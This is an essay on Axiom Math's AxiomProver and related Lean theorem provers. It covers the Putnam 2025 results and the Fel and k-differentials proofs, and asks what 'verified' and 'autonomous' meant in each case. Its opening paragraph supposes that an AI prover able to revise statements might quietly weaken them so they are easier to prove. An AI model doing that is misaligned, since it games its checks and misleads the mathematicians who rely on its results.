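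A system that can revise statements during unsupervised training may make them easier to prove instead of correcting them. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helped two experts formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities. When the system detected that a statement was wrong, it could revise it without help. The researchers present this as an advance on earlier provers, and it is one as long as an expert reads the revision.

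Axiom's loop avoids part of this problem. If the conjecturer writes its statements directly in Lean, there is no informal original to misrepresent, and the refutation of Euler's formula disproves exactly what the code states. But when the system translates a theorem into English, a mistake could still turn a correct result into a false one, and the kernel would not detect it.

Hong replied in the Latent Space interview that "Anything that can be specified can be proven" and that people are bad at specifying what they want. Taken literally, the first part is wrong. The false statement 2 = 3 is easy to specify, and Gödel showed in 1931 that any reasonable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements that one can neither prove nor refute. She presumably means that proofs will become easy to produce while good specifications stay scarce. If so, she may well be right, but she is accepting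 the objection.

### A loop that improves itself

Axiom also claims that proving theorems helps its system prove more of them, because new theorems enrich the knowledge base, which allows better conjectures, which give the prover better practice. The company says it is building "the AlphaGo for mathematics, but with infinite branching".

The loop needs a prover that is already competent, but there was little Lean code to train one on. Hong told Turing Post that there were more than a trillion tokens of Python (a token is a word or a piece of one) and only about 10 million of Lean, a 100,000-fold gap. Her Lean figure is probably too low, since it would mean that Mathlib, with nearly two million lines, averages only about five tokens a line. The gap was still enormous, and Axiom planned to fill it by translating existing mathematics into Lean. But a model needs to know Lean well to translate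 into it, which Hong called a "chicken and egg" problem.

This objection is much weaker now, because the shortage of Lean code seems to have been an early problem. Axiom's *Notes from the frontier*, a list of its posts, includes a November 2026 formalization of the minimal model program that runs to 2.1 million lines, more than all of Mathlib.

I think the more serious objection concerns the conjecturer.

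The kernel checks whether the prover's proofs are correct, but there is no comparable check on whether the conjecturer's statements are worth proposing. The conjecturer could therefore go on indefinitely producing statements that are true and new but pointless. Go avoids this problem because it has a fixed board and a winner, and a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

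Researchers have mostly used rough proxies for whether a conjecture is interesting. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate 12,289 conjectures from 40 Mathlib files. It kept the 3,776 that were valid Lean and "non-trivial", meaning that `aesop`, a general-purpose search tactic, could not prove them. This filter removes the easiest statements, but a clumsy restatement of a known theorem could pass it. Training on the conjectures still improved a prover.

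*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a system closer to what Axiom wants. It alternates between conjecturing and proving, with its earlier proofs available as examples, and it rediscovered a research-level theorem. This is good evidence that the loop can produce real mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the loop can produce conjectures that would surprise a specialist, because the paper describes the statements it highlights as "relatively natural to conjecture".

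*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) gives a mathematical description of such a loop. It treats theorems as points in a graph and writes succ(*x*, *f*) for the probability that a prover *f* produces a correct proof of theorem *x*. Two theorems *x* and *y* can be neighbours only if

|succ(*x*, *f*) − succ(*y*, *f*)| ≤ ε

for every prover *f* in the class under study, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.1, a prover that succeeds on *x* 40% of the time must succeed on *y* between 30% and 50% of the time. One kind of conjecturer takes a random step from a theorem to a neighbour. A chain of such steps can lead to theorems far beyond the prover's current ability, with practice at each stage. But the chain has to exist, and the paper's first result assumes a condition on how well connected the graph is. If a theorem needs an idea that no slightly easier theorem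 uses, small steps may never reach it. The definition also treats every theorem alike, whether or not a mathematician would care about it.

Axiom's essay refers to "intrinsic motivations" that would guide the conjecturer but doesn't define them. Hong acknowledged to Thought Economics that conjecturing "remains an open research problem", because one can't run a conjecture and see whether it works. Her partial answers are to search for counterexamples first, to combine Lean with ordinary language, and to let people study the examples that the discovery team's models generate. These are reasonable ways to find conjectures, but the last still requires a person.

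### From mathematics to other reasoning

Axiom also expects skill in mathematics to carry over to other subjects. Hong told Thought Economics that a model strong in mathematics is likely to be strong at coding, and that one strong in both often does well at legal reasoning. She added that many of the best law students have backgrounds in science and engineering. But law schools choose their students, and people who do well in one demanding subject often do well in another, so the example doesn't show that training a model on proofs would teach it legal reasoning.

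The best evidence for transfer beyond mathematics is Axiom's high score on Verina, but those tasks are still close to mathematics because they also require proofs in Lean. Axiom has published no comparable result for law or science.

In the founding essay the company goes further and says that protein folding, quantum theory and economic models all reduce to mathematical structures. But someone still has to find out which structure is right, and a biologist can't learn what a cell contains from a proof. Hong seems to accept this, because she describes mathematics as the "algorithmic pillar" of AI for science and leaves the experiments to companies such as Periodic Labs. She also told Turing Post that her model might not be very good at poetry. So she expects the skill to transfer to law but not literature, and it isn't clear what evidence would show where the transfer stops.

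She is less cautious about verification. According to Latent Space, she believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, requires it, and says, "We do not believe there is any other possible future." This is a much stronger claim than saying that verification helps. A DeepSeek model working in ordinary language scored 103 out of 120 on the Putnam contest that Axiom used as its own test, so AI could already reason well without a proof checker.

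### What "superintelligence" would require

Hong prefers the word "superintelligence" to AGI, and explains the difference by picturing problems on a plate. Easy problems are in the middle, and the hardest goals, such as curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, are at different points on the rim. AGI would spread out from the middle until it covered the plate, while superintelligence, as she uses the word, goes straight to one point on the rim.

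By that definition, a system could be superintelligent in mathematics just by proving very hard statements that people gave it. Riemann, for example, stated his hypothesis in 1859, so a system would only have to prove it. According to ifeng's report on Axiom, the company proved one of its results, which Hong herself uses as an example, nine days after Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, had proved it.

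The founding essay sets a higher standard. Its reasoning engine would "autonomously explore mathematical space and generate new theories", which requires finding the right statements and building theories as well as proving things. The history of equations shows how different these tasks are. By the middle of the 16th century, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations of degree three and four, and for more than two centuries they looked for one for degree five. The right statement was that no general formula exists, which Niels Abel proved in 1824. Évariste Galois then developed a theory of which equations can be solved by a formula, based on the ways of exchanging an equation's roots, and this grew into group theory. Axiom's essay also credits Galois with the impossibility result, but Abel had already proved it.

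Proof is the easiest of these to train and test, because the kernel can check whether a proof is correct. Hong told Turing Post that benchmarks for research mathematics were "totally lacking". She estimated that a contest problem with a proved solution costs $200 to $300 to produce, and one at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam about $1,000. The main difficulty for theory building is time rather than money, because a new definition's value becomes clear when other people use it, which may take decades.

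Machines can already do a modest version of theory building that Hong calls "library learning", which means introducing concepts that make later lemmas easier. In the Brascamp–Lieb project, which took less than two weeks and produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean, Liu and colleagues' system added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. These were intermediate steps towards a theorem that a mathematician had already proved, and they did not offer a new way of understanding the subject.

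A prover may need much more theory than Mathlib contains. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long worked with Lean, commented on the library's coverage in a discussion that Zheng (2025) started with *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*. He wrote that Mathlib was just about ready for him to state the main result of his 30-year-old doctoral thesis, but a long way from covering the main steps of its proof. In December 2025, a system limited to the library's existing concepts could not have begun on much of modern number theory.

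### What Axiom had built by February 2026

Only the prover existed. Axiom Math describes AxiomProver as an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover", meaning that several AI agents work on a problem without human help. In that description, it doesn't give the number of agents or explain how they divide the work. In January 2026 it promised a technical report. That month, Liu and colleagues complained that most such systems were closed and came with few details.

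ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) reports that Axiom starts with existing foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, and trains them further on Lean. Blockchain News' *AxiomProver solves 9 of 12 Putnam problems via ThinkyMachines Tinker* says that the company used Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab for adapting existing models. These secondary accounts are consistent, and a start-up with $64 million had good reason not to train a large language model from scratch.

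ZenML also mentions recursive decomposition, splitting a goal into smaller goals and splitting those again if necessary. To prove the theorem about polynomials and primes, a system might first prove that the values at multiples of *p* are divisible by *p*, then that a polynomial with infinitely many equal values is constant. *Hilbert* describes a published system that works like this. In its system, a general model reasons in ordinary language, a specialized model writes Lean, and a search tool finds relevant theorems. When the specialized model can't prove something, the system breaks it up and uses Lean's error messages to repair the pieces.

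Hong told Turing Post that Axiom takes a similar hybrid approach, unlike AlphaProof, which she calls purely formal. An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this was a good choice. Their system solved 4 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam without a tool that first worked out proofs in ordinary language, and 11 with it. On the last problem, A5, the main agent kept getting stuck when its working text grew too long. The system solved it after they had it hand the hardest lemma to a separate agent.

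### The Putnam contest

Axiom's main public test was the same contest, the Putnam, held on 6 December 2025. It has two three-hour sessions of six problems each. Axiom says in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that an official proctor passed on the problems after each session began, and that AxiomProver had solved eight by 16:00 Pacific time, when the exam ended. It solved the other four later.

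Hong gave Thought Economics a different figure, saying that "We scored 90 out of 120", which would mean nine solved problems. Blockchain News also reports nine, in an article that draws on posts from 11 December. The simplest explanation is that Axiom solved the ninth problem after the exam but before the last three, and that Hong was using this later count. Axiom's own report and its repository of proofs both list eight solutions by the deadline, which would earn 80 points if graders gave every proof full marks.

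Hong said that 90 points would have beaten all of roughly 4,000 contestants "last year". According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, 4,329 students took the 2025 exam. On that exam, 90 points would have been below the top score of 110.

Axiom Math's repository lists the time each proof took and its length:

| Problem | Solved by the deadline? | Minutes | Lines of Lean |
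|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | 110 | 652 |
| A2 | Yes | 185 | 556 |
| A3 | Yes | 165 | 1,333 |
| A4 | Yes | 107 | 960 |
| A5 | No | 518 | 2,054 |
| A6 | No | 259 | 588 |
| B1 | Yes | 270 | 1,386 |
| B2 | Yes | 65 | 417 |
| B3 | Yes | 43 | 340 |
| B4 | No | 112 | 1,061 |
| B5 | Yes | 354 | 1,495 |
| B6 | No | 494 | 1,019 |

Axiom counts B1 and B5 as finished in time, though their reported times are longer than the three-hour second session. These times may be totals for agents running in parallel, or they may come from a later run. Anyone can check the proofs, but Axiom is the only source for when AxiomProver found them.

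The solutions are more informative than the score. Problem A4 asks for the smallest *k* for which there are 2,025 *k*-by-*k* matrices, arranged in a circle, such that two different matrices commute (give the same product in either order) exactly when they are neighbours. Axiom's mathematicians suspected that the answer was 3 but had constructions only for circles of up to ten. Although a person had posed the problem, AxiomProver found a new way to look at it, which was to give each matrix a direction in space and let it project everything onto that direction. Two such projections onto different lines commute exactly when the lines are perpendicular, so the problem becomes finding 2,025 directions in which only neighbours are at right angles.

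Almost no one at the company could solve A6, which is about divisibility by powers of 2, but AxiomProver solved it with a long calculation that Axiom calls "brute force". On A5, the system and the team had the same idea, which takes a couple of paragraphs to explain in English but took more than 2,000 lines in Lean.

AxiomProver solved B1, a geometry problem, without special software for geometry. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a discussion Zhao (2026) opened on the Lean community's forum, Joseph Myers called this a potentially useful sign of general methods, which a prover needs in areas where Mathlib is thin. He cautioned that school geometry is still close to Mathlib's core. He also would have liked several AIs to attempt each problem many times, since a single solution doesn't show how reliably a system finds it.

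ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle solved 10. Liu and colleagues matched Axiom's 12 in January 2026 using Claude Code, a general coding agent, without a specially trained prover. They budgeted about $50 for most problems and about $1,000 for A5, and they started from formal statements that the Seed-Prover team had written. By June, *LEAP* (2026) reported solving all 12 in a total of 822 minutes, against 2,682 for Axiom, though the models and settings differ too much for a fair comparison.

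None of this tested the ability to propose conjectures. Contest problems come with a statement, or at least a precise question, and someone has already made sure that an answer exists. Axiom acknowledged the difference in its Putnam report. It described the current workflow as "humans pose problems, machines find proofs" and said of research, which involves new definitions and theories, "We're not there yet." The division of labour was the same in April 2026, when *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* noted that AxiomProver "was not being asked to choose the main theorems".

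## What "verified" and "autonomous" meant in the February 2026 results

Wired reported on 4 February 2026 that Axiom's system had solved four open problems. The papers are *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one*, *Almost all primes are partially regular* and *Dead ends in square-free digit walks*. The meanings of "verified" and "autonomous" differed between the first two. For Fel's conjecture, AxiomProver produced a complete Lean proof from a statement in ordinary language. For the conjecture about k-differentials, it found the argument, but Lean checked only one step.

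Dawei Chen, of Boston College, brought the k-differentials problem to Ono at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in January 2026. The paper is dated 4 February, so finding the proof and writing it up took five weeks at most.

### What the k-differentials conjecture settles

Two equilateral triangles of the same size, glued together along all three edges, form a surface like a flat pillow. It is flat everywhere except at its three corners. The angle around an ordinary point is 360°, but the angle around a corner is 60° + 60° = 120°, a third of a full turn. Roughly speaking, a *k*-differential describes a surface like this one, flat except at some special points, where the angle is a multiple of 1/*k* of a full turn. For the pillow, *k* is 3.

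Geometers want to know when they can deform one such surface into another without changing its list of angles. To show that they can't, they look for a quantity that no such deformation changes, such as spin parity. To find it, geometers join *k* copies of the surface into a larger surface on which every angle is a whole number of full turns. The spin parity is even or odd depending on whether a certain space of functions on the larger surface has even or odd dimension. Three copies of the pillow contain six triangles, which form a hexagon. Gluing its opposite sides together gives the surface of a doughnut, where the dimension is 1, so the pillow's parity is odd. The dimension is hard to compute when the larger surface has many holes, which can happen even when the original is a sphere.

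In *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*, Chen and Gendron (2021) looked for a rule that gives the parity for spheres and doughnuts directly from the list of angles. When *k* is odd, their geometric argument reduced to a statement about whole numbers that they could not prove. They checked it for every *k* up to 21, stated it as a conjecture, and marked the theorems that depended on it as conditional.

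A proof of the conjecture makes those theorems unconditional. It does not classify the surfaces with more holes, a problem that remains largely open for *k* of 3 or more. On a sphere, all the surfaces with a given list of angles already form one connected family, so the rule gives that family's parity but isn't needed to tell families apart.

### The counting problem

Choose an odd number *k* and a whole number *n* such that neither *n* nor *n* + 1 has a factor in common with *k*. Let *m* = (*k* − 1)/2. The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers (*b*₁, *b*₂) that meet three conditions:

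- both numbers are between 1 and *m*;
- their sum is greater than *m*;
- *b*₂ and *n* × *b*₁ leave the same remainder on division by *k*.

*N* is the number of pairs. The conjecture is that *N* and ⌊(*k* + 1)/4⌋ are either both even or both odd, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With *k* = 5 and *n* = 2, *m* is 2. If *b*₁ is 1, *b*₂ must be 2, and their sum, 3, is large enough. If *b*₁ is 2, *b*₂ would have to be 4, which is too large. So only (1, 2) counts, and *N* = 1. The other side is ⌊6/4⌋ = 1, so both numbers are odd. They don't have to be equal; in Chen and Gendron's table, *k* = 19 and *n* = 2 give 1 and 5.

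AxiomProver's route starts by replacing the count with a sum. For any whole number *a*, let

*F*(*a*) = ⌊(*a* + *m*)/*k*⌋ + ⌊(2*a* + *m*)/*k*⌋ + … + ⌊(*ma* + *m*)/*k*⌋.

Then *N* = *F*(*n* + 1) − *F*(*n*). In the example, *F*(3) = ⌊5/5⌋ + ⌊8/5⌋ = 1 + 1 = 2, and *F*(2) = ⌊4/5⌋ + ⌊6/5⌋ = 0 + 1 = 1. The difference is 1, as expected.

The identity holds term by term. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds *b* to the numerator of the *b*th fraction. After rounding, the term rises by 1 if *b* is the first number of a counted pair and otherwise stays the same. In the example, the first term rises from 0 to 1, which corresponds to the pair (1, 2), and the second term stays at 1.

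### How Jacobi symbols finish the proof

To settle the remaining question of when *F*(*a*) is odd, AxiomProver used Jacobi symbols, a standard tool of number theory. The Jacobi symbol (*a*/*k*) is +1 or −1 when *k* is odd and has no factor in common with *a*. If *k* is prime, the symbol is +1 when *a* leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by *k*, and −1 when it doesn't. For example, squares that are not multiples of 5 leave a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 5, so (2/5) and (3/5) are both −1. For other values of *k*, the symbol is the product of the symbols for *k*'s prime factors.

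Two nineteenth-century lemmas give ways to compute the symbol by counting. Let *S*(*a*) = ⌊*a*/*k*⌋ + ⌊2*a*/*k*⌋ + … + ⌊*ma*/*k*⌋, the same sum as *F*(*a*) but without the added *m*. Let *R*(*a*) be how many of the numbers *a*, 2*a*, …, *ma* leave a remainder greater than *m*. Eisenstein's lemma is that, for odd *a*, the symbol is −1 exactly when *S*(*a*) is odd. The Gauss–Schering lemma is that, for odd or even *a*, the symbol is −1 exactly when *R*(*a*) is odd.

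These two counts add up to *F*(*a*), because the extra *m* raises a term by 1 exactly when the remainder is greater than *m*. There are then two cases.

If *a* is odd, *S*(*a*) and *R*(*a*) are both odd or both even, since they determine the same symbol, so their sum *F*(*a*) is even. For *a* = 3 and *k* = 5, both counts are 1, so *F*(3) = 2.

Eisenstein's lemma requires an odd number, so if *a* is even, we apply it to *a* + *k*, which is odd and has the same symbol. Replacing *a* with *a* + *k* adds 1 + 2 + … + *m* to *S*, which equals (*k*² − 1)/8. So *F*(*a*) is odd exactly when (*k*² − 1)/8 is odd, and checking the remainders of *k* on division by 8 shows that this happens exactly when ⌊(*k* + 1)/4⌋ is odd. For *a* = 2 and *k* = 5, *F*(2) = 1 and (25 − 1)/8 = 3, both odd.

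One of *n* and *n* + 1 is odd and the other is even. In the difference *F*(*n* + 1) − *F*(*n*), the odd one contributes an even number and the even one contributes a number with the same parity as ⌊(*k* + 1)/4⌋, which proves the conjecture.

The argument uses nothing beyond a good undergraduate course in number theory. The hard part was noticing that ⌊(*k* + 1)/4⌋, which looks like arithmetic left over from geometry, is odd exactly when the Jacobi symbol (2/*k*) is −1. In the k-differentials paper, Chen and colleagues call AxiomProver's reduction the "key elusive step".

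### What Lean checked, and what it did not

AxiomProver worked on this problem in two stages. Axiom's staff first gave it the bare conjecture, with no reference to Chen and Gendron's paper, no geometry and no hint about Jacobi symbols, and it returned the route above. They then wrote out the identity *N* = *F*(*n* + 1) − *F*(*n*) as a separate problem for it to prove in Lean. This second stage was an end-to-end run, meaning that the system received only the problem text and produced both the formal statement and the proof without human help. However, the problem was a single lemma that people had chosen.

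| Step in the argument | Who found it | Did Lean check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The parity rule follows from the counting conjecture | Chen and Gendron | No |
| *N* = *F*(*n* + 1) − *F*(*n*) | AxiomProver | Yes |
| The parity of *F*(*a*), from Jacobi symbols | AxiomProver | No |
| The two previous steps prove the conjecture | AxiomProver | No |

A simplified version of what the kernel checked looks like this, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

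```lean
def N (k n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 (k / 2) ×ˢ Finset.Icc 1 (k / 2)).filter
    fun b => k / 2 < b.1 + b.2 ∧ b.2 ≡ n * b.1 [MOD k]).card

def F (k a : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 (k / 2), (a * i + k / 2) / k

theorem identity (k n : ℕ) (hk : Odd k) :
    N k n + F k n = F k (n + 1) := by
  sorry
```

Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so `k / 2` is *m* when *k* is odd. The first definition counts the pairs of numbers from 1 to *m* that meet the other two conditions. The second is the sum *F*. The code contains no surfaces, angles or Jacobi symbols, nor does it contain ⌊(*k* + 1)/4⌋. Someone who saw only the formal statement could not guess which conjecture it helped to prove.

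The simplified version also leaves out the condition about common factors. The task that Axiom's staff wrote included it, but AxiomProver's proof never used it, and the system marked it as unused with an underscore before its name. AxiomProver therefore proved a slightly more general identity than the staff had asked for. For instance, *k* = 9 and *n* = 3 share a factor of 3, but the identity still holds, since *F*(4) − *F*(3) = 4 − 3 = 1 and the only pair that counts is (4, 3). Exposing harmless extra conditions, which people often overlook, is a small benefit of writing proofs in code.

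Chen and colleagues explain that formalizing the Jacobi-symbol step would have meant first formalizing the lemmas of Eisenstein and of Gauss and Schering. They reasonably chose not to, because they wanted to test whether the system could discover new proofs, not whether it could build a library. There is little cause to doubt the unformalized step. It takes about a page and rests on results more than a century old, and a number theorist could check it in an afternoon. But it contains the new idea that made the paper worth writing, and only human readers checked it. Lean was used for the step where a person would be most likely to miscount by one.

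Axiom could have narrowed the gap with fairly little work. A theorem in Lean can take other results as hypotheses, so AxiomProver could have proved the entire conjecture assuming the two old lemmas. The kernel would then have checked everything except the lemmas and the geometry. Axiom later adopted this kind of practice. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* labels a September 2026 result on card shuffling "assuming existing literature" and one on the Rogers–Ramanujan identities "conditional on two stated literature inputs". Readers can see from these labels, but not from the word "verified" alone, where to look for an error.

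The evidence for the first stage is also of a different kind. Anyone can rerun the Lean check on the identity, but the files that Chen and colleagues list for the project come from the second stage. The claim that AxiomProver found the Jacobi-symbol route without hints rests on their account, which Lean can't check. The account is credible because one of the five authors, Dawei Chen, doesn't work for Axiom and had studied the problem for years.

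### Two versions of the paper, and the press

Chen and colleagues disclosed these limits in the February version. In the abstract they write that the system formalized "the proof of the combinatorial identity", and in the appendix they name the lemma they left out. The July 2026 version keeps this explanation and adds that, after receiving its input files, AxiomProver got no feedback, hints or corrections while it produced the Lean code. It also changes "Jacobi-sum reformulation" in the appendix to "Jacobi-symbol", because Jacobi sums are a different object in number theory.

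Someone who read the news but not the abstract might have thought that Lean had checked the whole proof. Harvey wrote of a "complete, formally verified proof" five days after the announcement. He was correctly describing the proof of Fel's conjecture, but because Axiom had announced four solutions together, readers could easily have assumed that the phrase applied to all of them. Ono later described Axiom's journal work to Axios as a conventional paper "together with formal proof certificates", which could give readers the same impression. For the k-differentials paper, a certificate exists for only one lemma.

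### Fel's formula, worked for small cases

The gaps of a set of coins are the whole amounts that one can't pay with them. For coins of 3 and 5, the gaps are 1, 2, 4 and 7. Fel defined a sequence of numbers *K*₀, *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on for each set of coins, and conjectured that one can compute all of them from the gaps and the coin values.

The original definition uses the degrees of syzygies, which record coincidences between payments. One can pay 15 either with five 3s or with three 5s, and for these two coins that is the only basic coincidence, so the only degree is 15. With coins of 4, 5 and 6 there are two basic coincidences, 4 + 6 = 5 + 5 and 4 + 4 + 4 = 6 + 6, which give the degrees 10 and 12. There is also a relation between those two relations, with degree 22. One takes powers of these degrees, adds and subtracts them in alternation, and divides by a fixed factor. For 3 and 5, the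 result is

*K*ₚ = 15ᵖ⁺¹ / ((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)),

so *K*₀ = 15/2.

Fel's formula gives the same result without using the 15. For *p* = 0, it is the number of gaps plus (the sum of the coins − 1)/2. For 3 and 5, that is 4 + 7/2 = 15/2. For 4, 5 and 6, the gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the formula gives 4 + 14/2 = 11. The direct calculation, (22³ − 10³ − 12³)/720 = 7,920/720, also gives 11.

The formula becomes more complicated as *p* grows. For *p* = 1, one adds the sum of the gaps, the number of gaps times half the sum of the coins, and a third term that depends only on the coins. For 3 and 5 this comes to 14 + 16 + 7.5 = 37.5, the same as 15²/6. Fel worked out the cases from *p* = 0 to *p* = 3 by direct calculation and saw the same polynomials turning up in each. The conjecture is that the pattern continues for every *p*:

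*K*ₚ = Σ C(*p*, *r*) *T*ₚ₋ᵣ(σ) *G*ᵣ + (2ᵖ⁺¹/(*p* + 1)) *T*ₚ₊₁(δ)

The sum runs over *r* from 0 to *p*, and C(*p*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *p*. *G*ᵣ is the sum of the *r*th powers of the gaps, and σ stands for the sums of powers of the coins (σ₁ = 3 + 5, σ₂ = 3² + 5²). δₖ is (σₖ − 1)/2ᵏ. The *T*s are the recurring polynomials, starting with *T*₀ = 1 and *T*₁(σ) = σ₁/2.

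### The generating-function proof

AxiomProver's proof uses generating functions, which store a list of numbers in the exponents or coefficients of a series. For coins of 3 and 5, the gaps become the polynomial *z* + *z*² + *z*⁴ + *z*⁷. The series 1/(1 − *z*) = 1 + *z* + *z*² + … stores all the whole numbers, so subtracting the gaps from it leaves the payable amounts. Multiplying what is left by (1 − *z*³)(1 − *z*⁵) gives 1 − *z*¹⁵, which contains the syzygy degree. This already connects the syzygies on one side with the gaps and the coins on the other:

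1 − *z*¹⁵ = (1 − *z*³)(1 − *z*⁵) × (1/(1 − *z*) − *z* − *z*² − *z*⁴ − *z*⁷)

The conjecture is about powers of these numbers, and replacing *z* with e*ᵗ* produces them. A gap *g* then appears as e*ᵍᵗ* = 1 + *gt* + *g*²*t*²/2 + *g*³*t*³/6 + …, so the coefficient of *t*ⁿ contains *g*ⁿ. Adding over all the gaps gives the *G*s. The same thing happens to the 15 on the left, and the factors for the coins become series whose coefficients give the polynomials *T*. Fel's formula for a given *p* comes from equating the two sides' coefficients of *t* raised to the number of coins plus *p*.

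The case *p* = 0 can be followed by hand. After moving the 15 to one side and everything else to the other, one compares the coefficients of *t*², because there are two coins. The 15 contributes 15²/2 = 112.5. The gaps contribute 15 × 4 = 60, and the term with 1/(1 − *z*) contributes 15 × 7/2 = 52.5. Dividing 112.5 = 60 + 52.5 by 15 gives 15/2 = 4 + 7/2 again.

The readable version of the proof fills about three pages, most of them routine algebra. The Lean version also has to justify every manipulation of an infinite series. *Proof of Concept* (2026), Axiom's post about the result, mentions "careful expansions, and a lot of bookkeeping".

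Lean users looked at the code within days. *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, a discussion Nguyễn (2026) opened on the Lean community's forum, shows how easy it was to confuse the four results. Adam Topaz first tested the files of another Axiom paper, found that they needed only elementary facts about whole numbers, and concluded that the mathematics was very far from the "theory-building" Axiom had advertised. He then found the right files, which also use Mathlib's material on Bernoulli numbers, a classical sequence that arises from the series *t*/(e*ᵗ* − 1). He called this proof "pretty impressive to have been done by AI" but didn't withdraw his objection to "theory-building". Kevin Buzzard agreed with him, suggesting that AxiomProver had solved a problem so that Fel could build a theory. That description seems fairer, since AxiomProver supplied the proof for a formula and definitions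 that were Fel's.

### The files that went in and came out

Axiom used much the same procedure for Fel's conjecture and for the k-differentials identity, and listed the files for each.

| | Fel's conjecture | The k-differentials identity |
|---|---|---|
| Problem text | `Fel_Conjecture.tex`, with the conjecture and its definitions | In `task.md` |
| Instruction | `task.md`, one line: "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." | In `task.md` |
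| Lean version | `.environment`, one line: `lean-4.26.0` | The same |
| Formal statement, by AxiomProver | `problem.lean` | `problem.lean` |
| Formal proof, by AxiomProver | `solution.lean` | `solution.lean` |
| Written by hand and not given to AxiomProver | `examples.sage` | `examples.py` |
| What the formal statement covers | The whole conjecture | One lemma |

For Fel's conjecture, "verified" has its full meaning. The kernel checked a proof of the entire formula for every set of coins and every *p*, and no step relies on a citation. A person still has to confirm that `problem.lean` states the conjecture faithfully.

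The check covers the code, not the paper that explains it. One definition in the Fel paper appears to have the wrong sign. Taken literally, it gives −15 instead of 15 as the alternating sum for coins of 3 and 5, which would make *K*₀ equal −15/2 and Fel's formula false. A few pages later Chen and colleagues give an equation with the right sign and use it from then on, so the proof is unaffected. The formal statement can't contain the mistake, because it would then be false and the kernel would have rejected any proof of it. People wrote the paper without AI, and referees and readers often miss slips like this in ordinary papers.

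Outsiders can also repeat the check more strictly than Axiom required in February. The repository page that Chen and colleagues maintain now has instructions for running Comparator, the slow and thorough checker from Lean's developers, so readers can test the code before trusting it, as Xena advises for AI-generated Lean code. The page also now lists a newer version of Lean, 4.34.0-rc2 instead of 4.26.0. Lean changes quickly enough to break old code, so somebody may have had to edit the files, and the current ones are not necessarily word for word what AxiomProver produced. That doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters a little to anyone who wants to study how the system works.

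### What "autonomous" covered

In its post on Fel's conjecture, Axiom claims "Zero human involvement" but limits this to what happened "After kickoff". From that point, the company's staff gave no hints, added no lemmas and didn't repair the proof by hand. In the forum discussion, Buzzard accepted that a machine had solved the problem "with no human involvement", and there is no reason to disagree about the run itself.

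But people had done a good deal before the run began. They chose the problem, partly because they expected AxiomProver to succeed. Axiom mentions in the post that, besides fitting well with Mathlib, the conjecture had enough structure that a clean formula ought to exist. Ono had also recently written a paper with Fel and Tewodros Amdeberhan on the same polynomials *T*, in which they proved two of Fel's other conjectures, so he was unusually well placed to judge which of the remaining questions was ready to be solved.

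People also wrote the problem text, which takes more judgement than it may seem. Axiom's file defined everything in the conjecture, including the polynomial that meant the system didn't have to work with minimal free resolutions.

The choice of definition for the polynomials *T* could matter even more. Fel had defined them by a long alternating sum of powers. In the paper, Chen and colleagues prefer an exponential generating function, the kind of series the proof depends on. If the input file did the same, its writers had already taken the first step towards the proof, perhaps without thinking of it as a hint. The rest would still have been AxiomProver's work, but the discovery would be somewhat less surprising. Axiom's post mentions only the "defining properties" of the polynomials.

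After the run, people wrote the paper, adding the history, the worked examples and the connection with Ramanujan. None of this changes the claim that AxiomProver proved the theorem by itself, but it does change how one should describe the result as research. A doctoral student who solves a problem that an adviser chose and carefully wrote out deserves full credit for the proof, but nobody would say the student worked with "zero human involvement".

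For the k-differentials conjecture, people intervened once more, between the two stages, to decide which part of the argument AxiomProver should formalize. The discovery was still arguably more autonomous than in Fel's case, although the result has a weaker claim to "verified". The conjecture came from geometry, nothing in its statement suggested Jacobi symbols, and the system had to bring in lemmas that the problem text didn't mention.

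Axiom gives almost no information about the runs that failed. In its post on Fel's conjecture, the company doesn't say how many attempts the system needed, how much computing it used, or how many other conjectures it had tried without success. A system that solves half the suitable problems it tries is much more useful to a mathematician than one that solves one in a hundred, and the February announcement would look the same either way. Axiom did add a fair warning that the post was "not a sweeping claim about automating research".

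Axiom's later descriptions of how people and AI shared the work vary by project. According to Axiom Math's list of publications, people and AI worked together for weeks on an October 2026 result about polynomials in three variables. Another result from that month concerns the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting values reach 1 quickly. Axiom asked AxiomProver to formalize and improve Mazur's work, and the company reports that the system "autonomously developed the refinement". People still chose the topic, but they seem to have let AxiomProver find out what improvement was possible, which is more than they had asked of it in February.

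## Whether the four problems were unsolved

Mathematicians call a problem open when they know of no solution. That covers very different situations, and Axiom's four results of February 2026 happen to include one of each:

- someone had posed the problem in print, and people had tried and failed to solve it;
- someone had posed it in print, but hardly anyone had tried;
- the people who solved it had also thought of it;
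- the people who solved it believed it was open, but somebody had answered it long before.

| Problem | Who posed it | Who is known to have tried it | Status before Axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-differentials | Chen and Gendron, 2021 | Chen and Gendron | Open after failed attempts |
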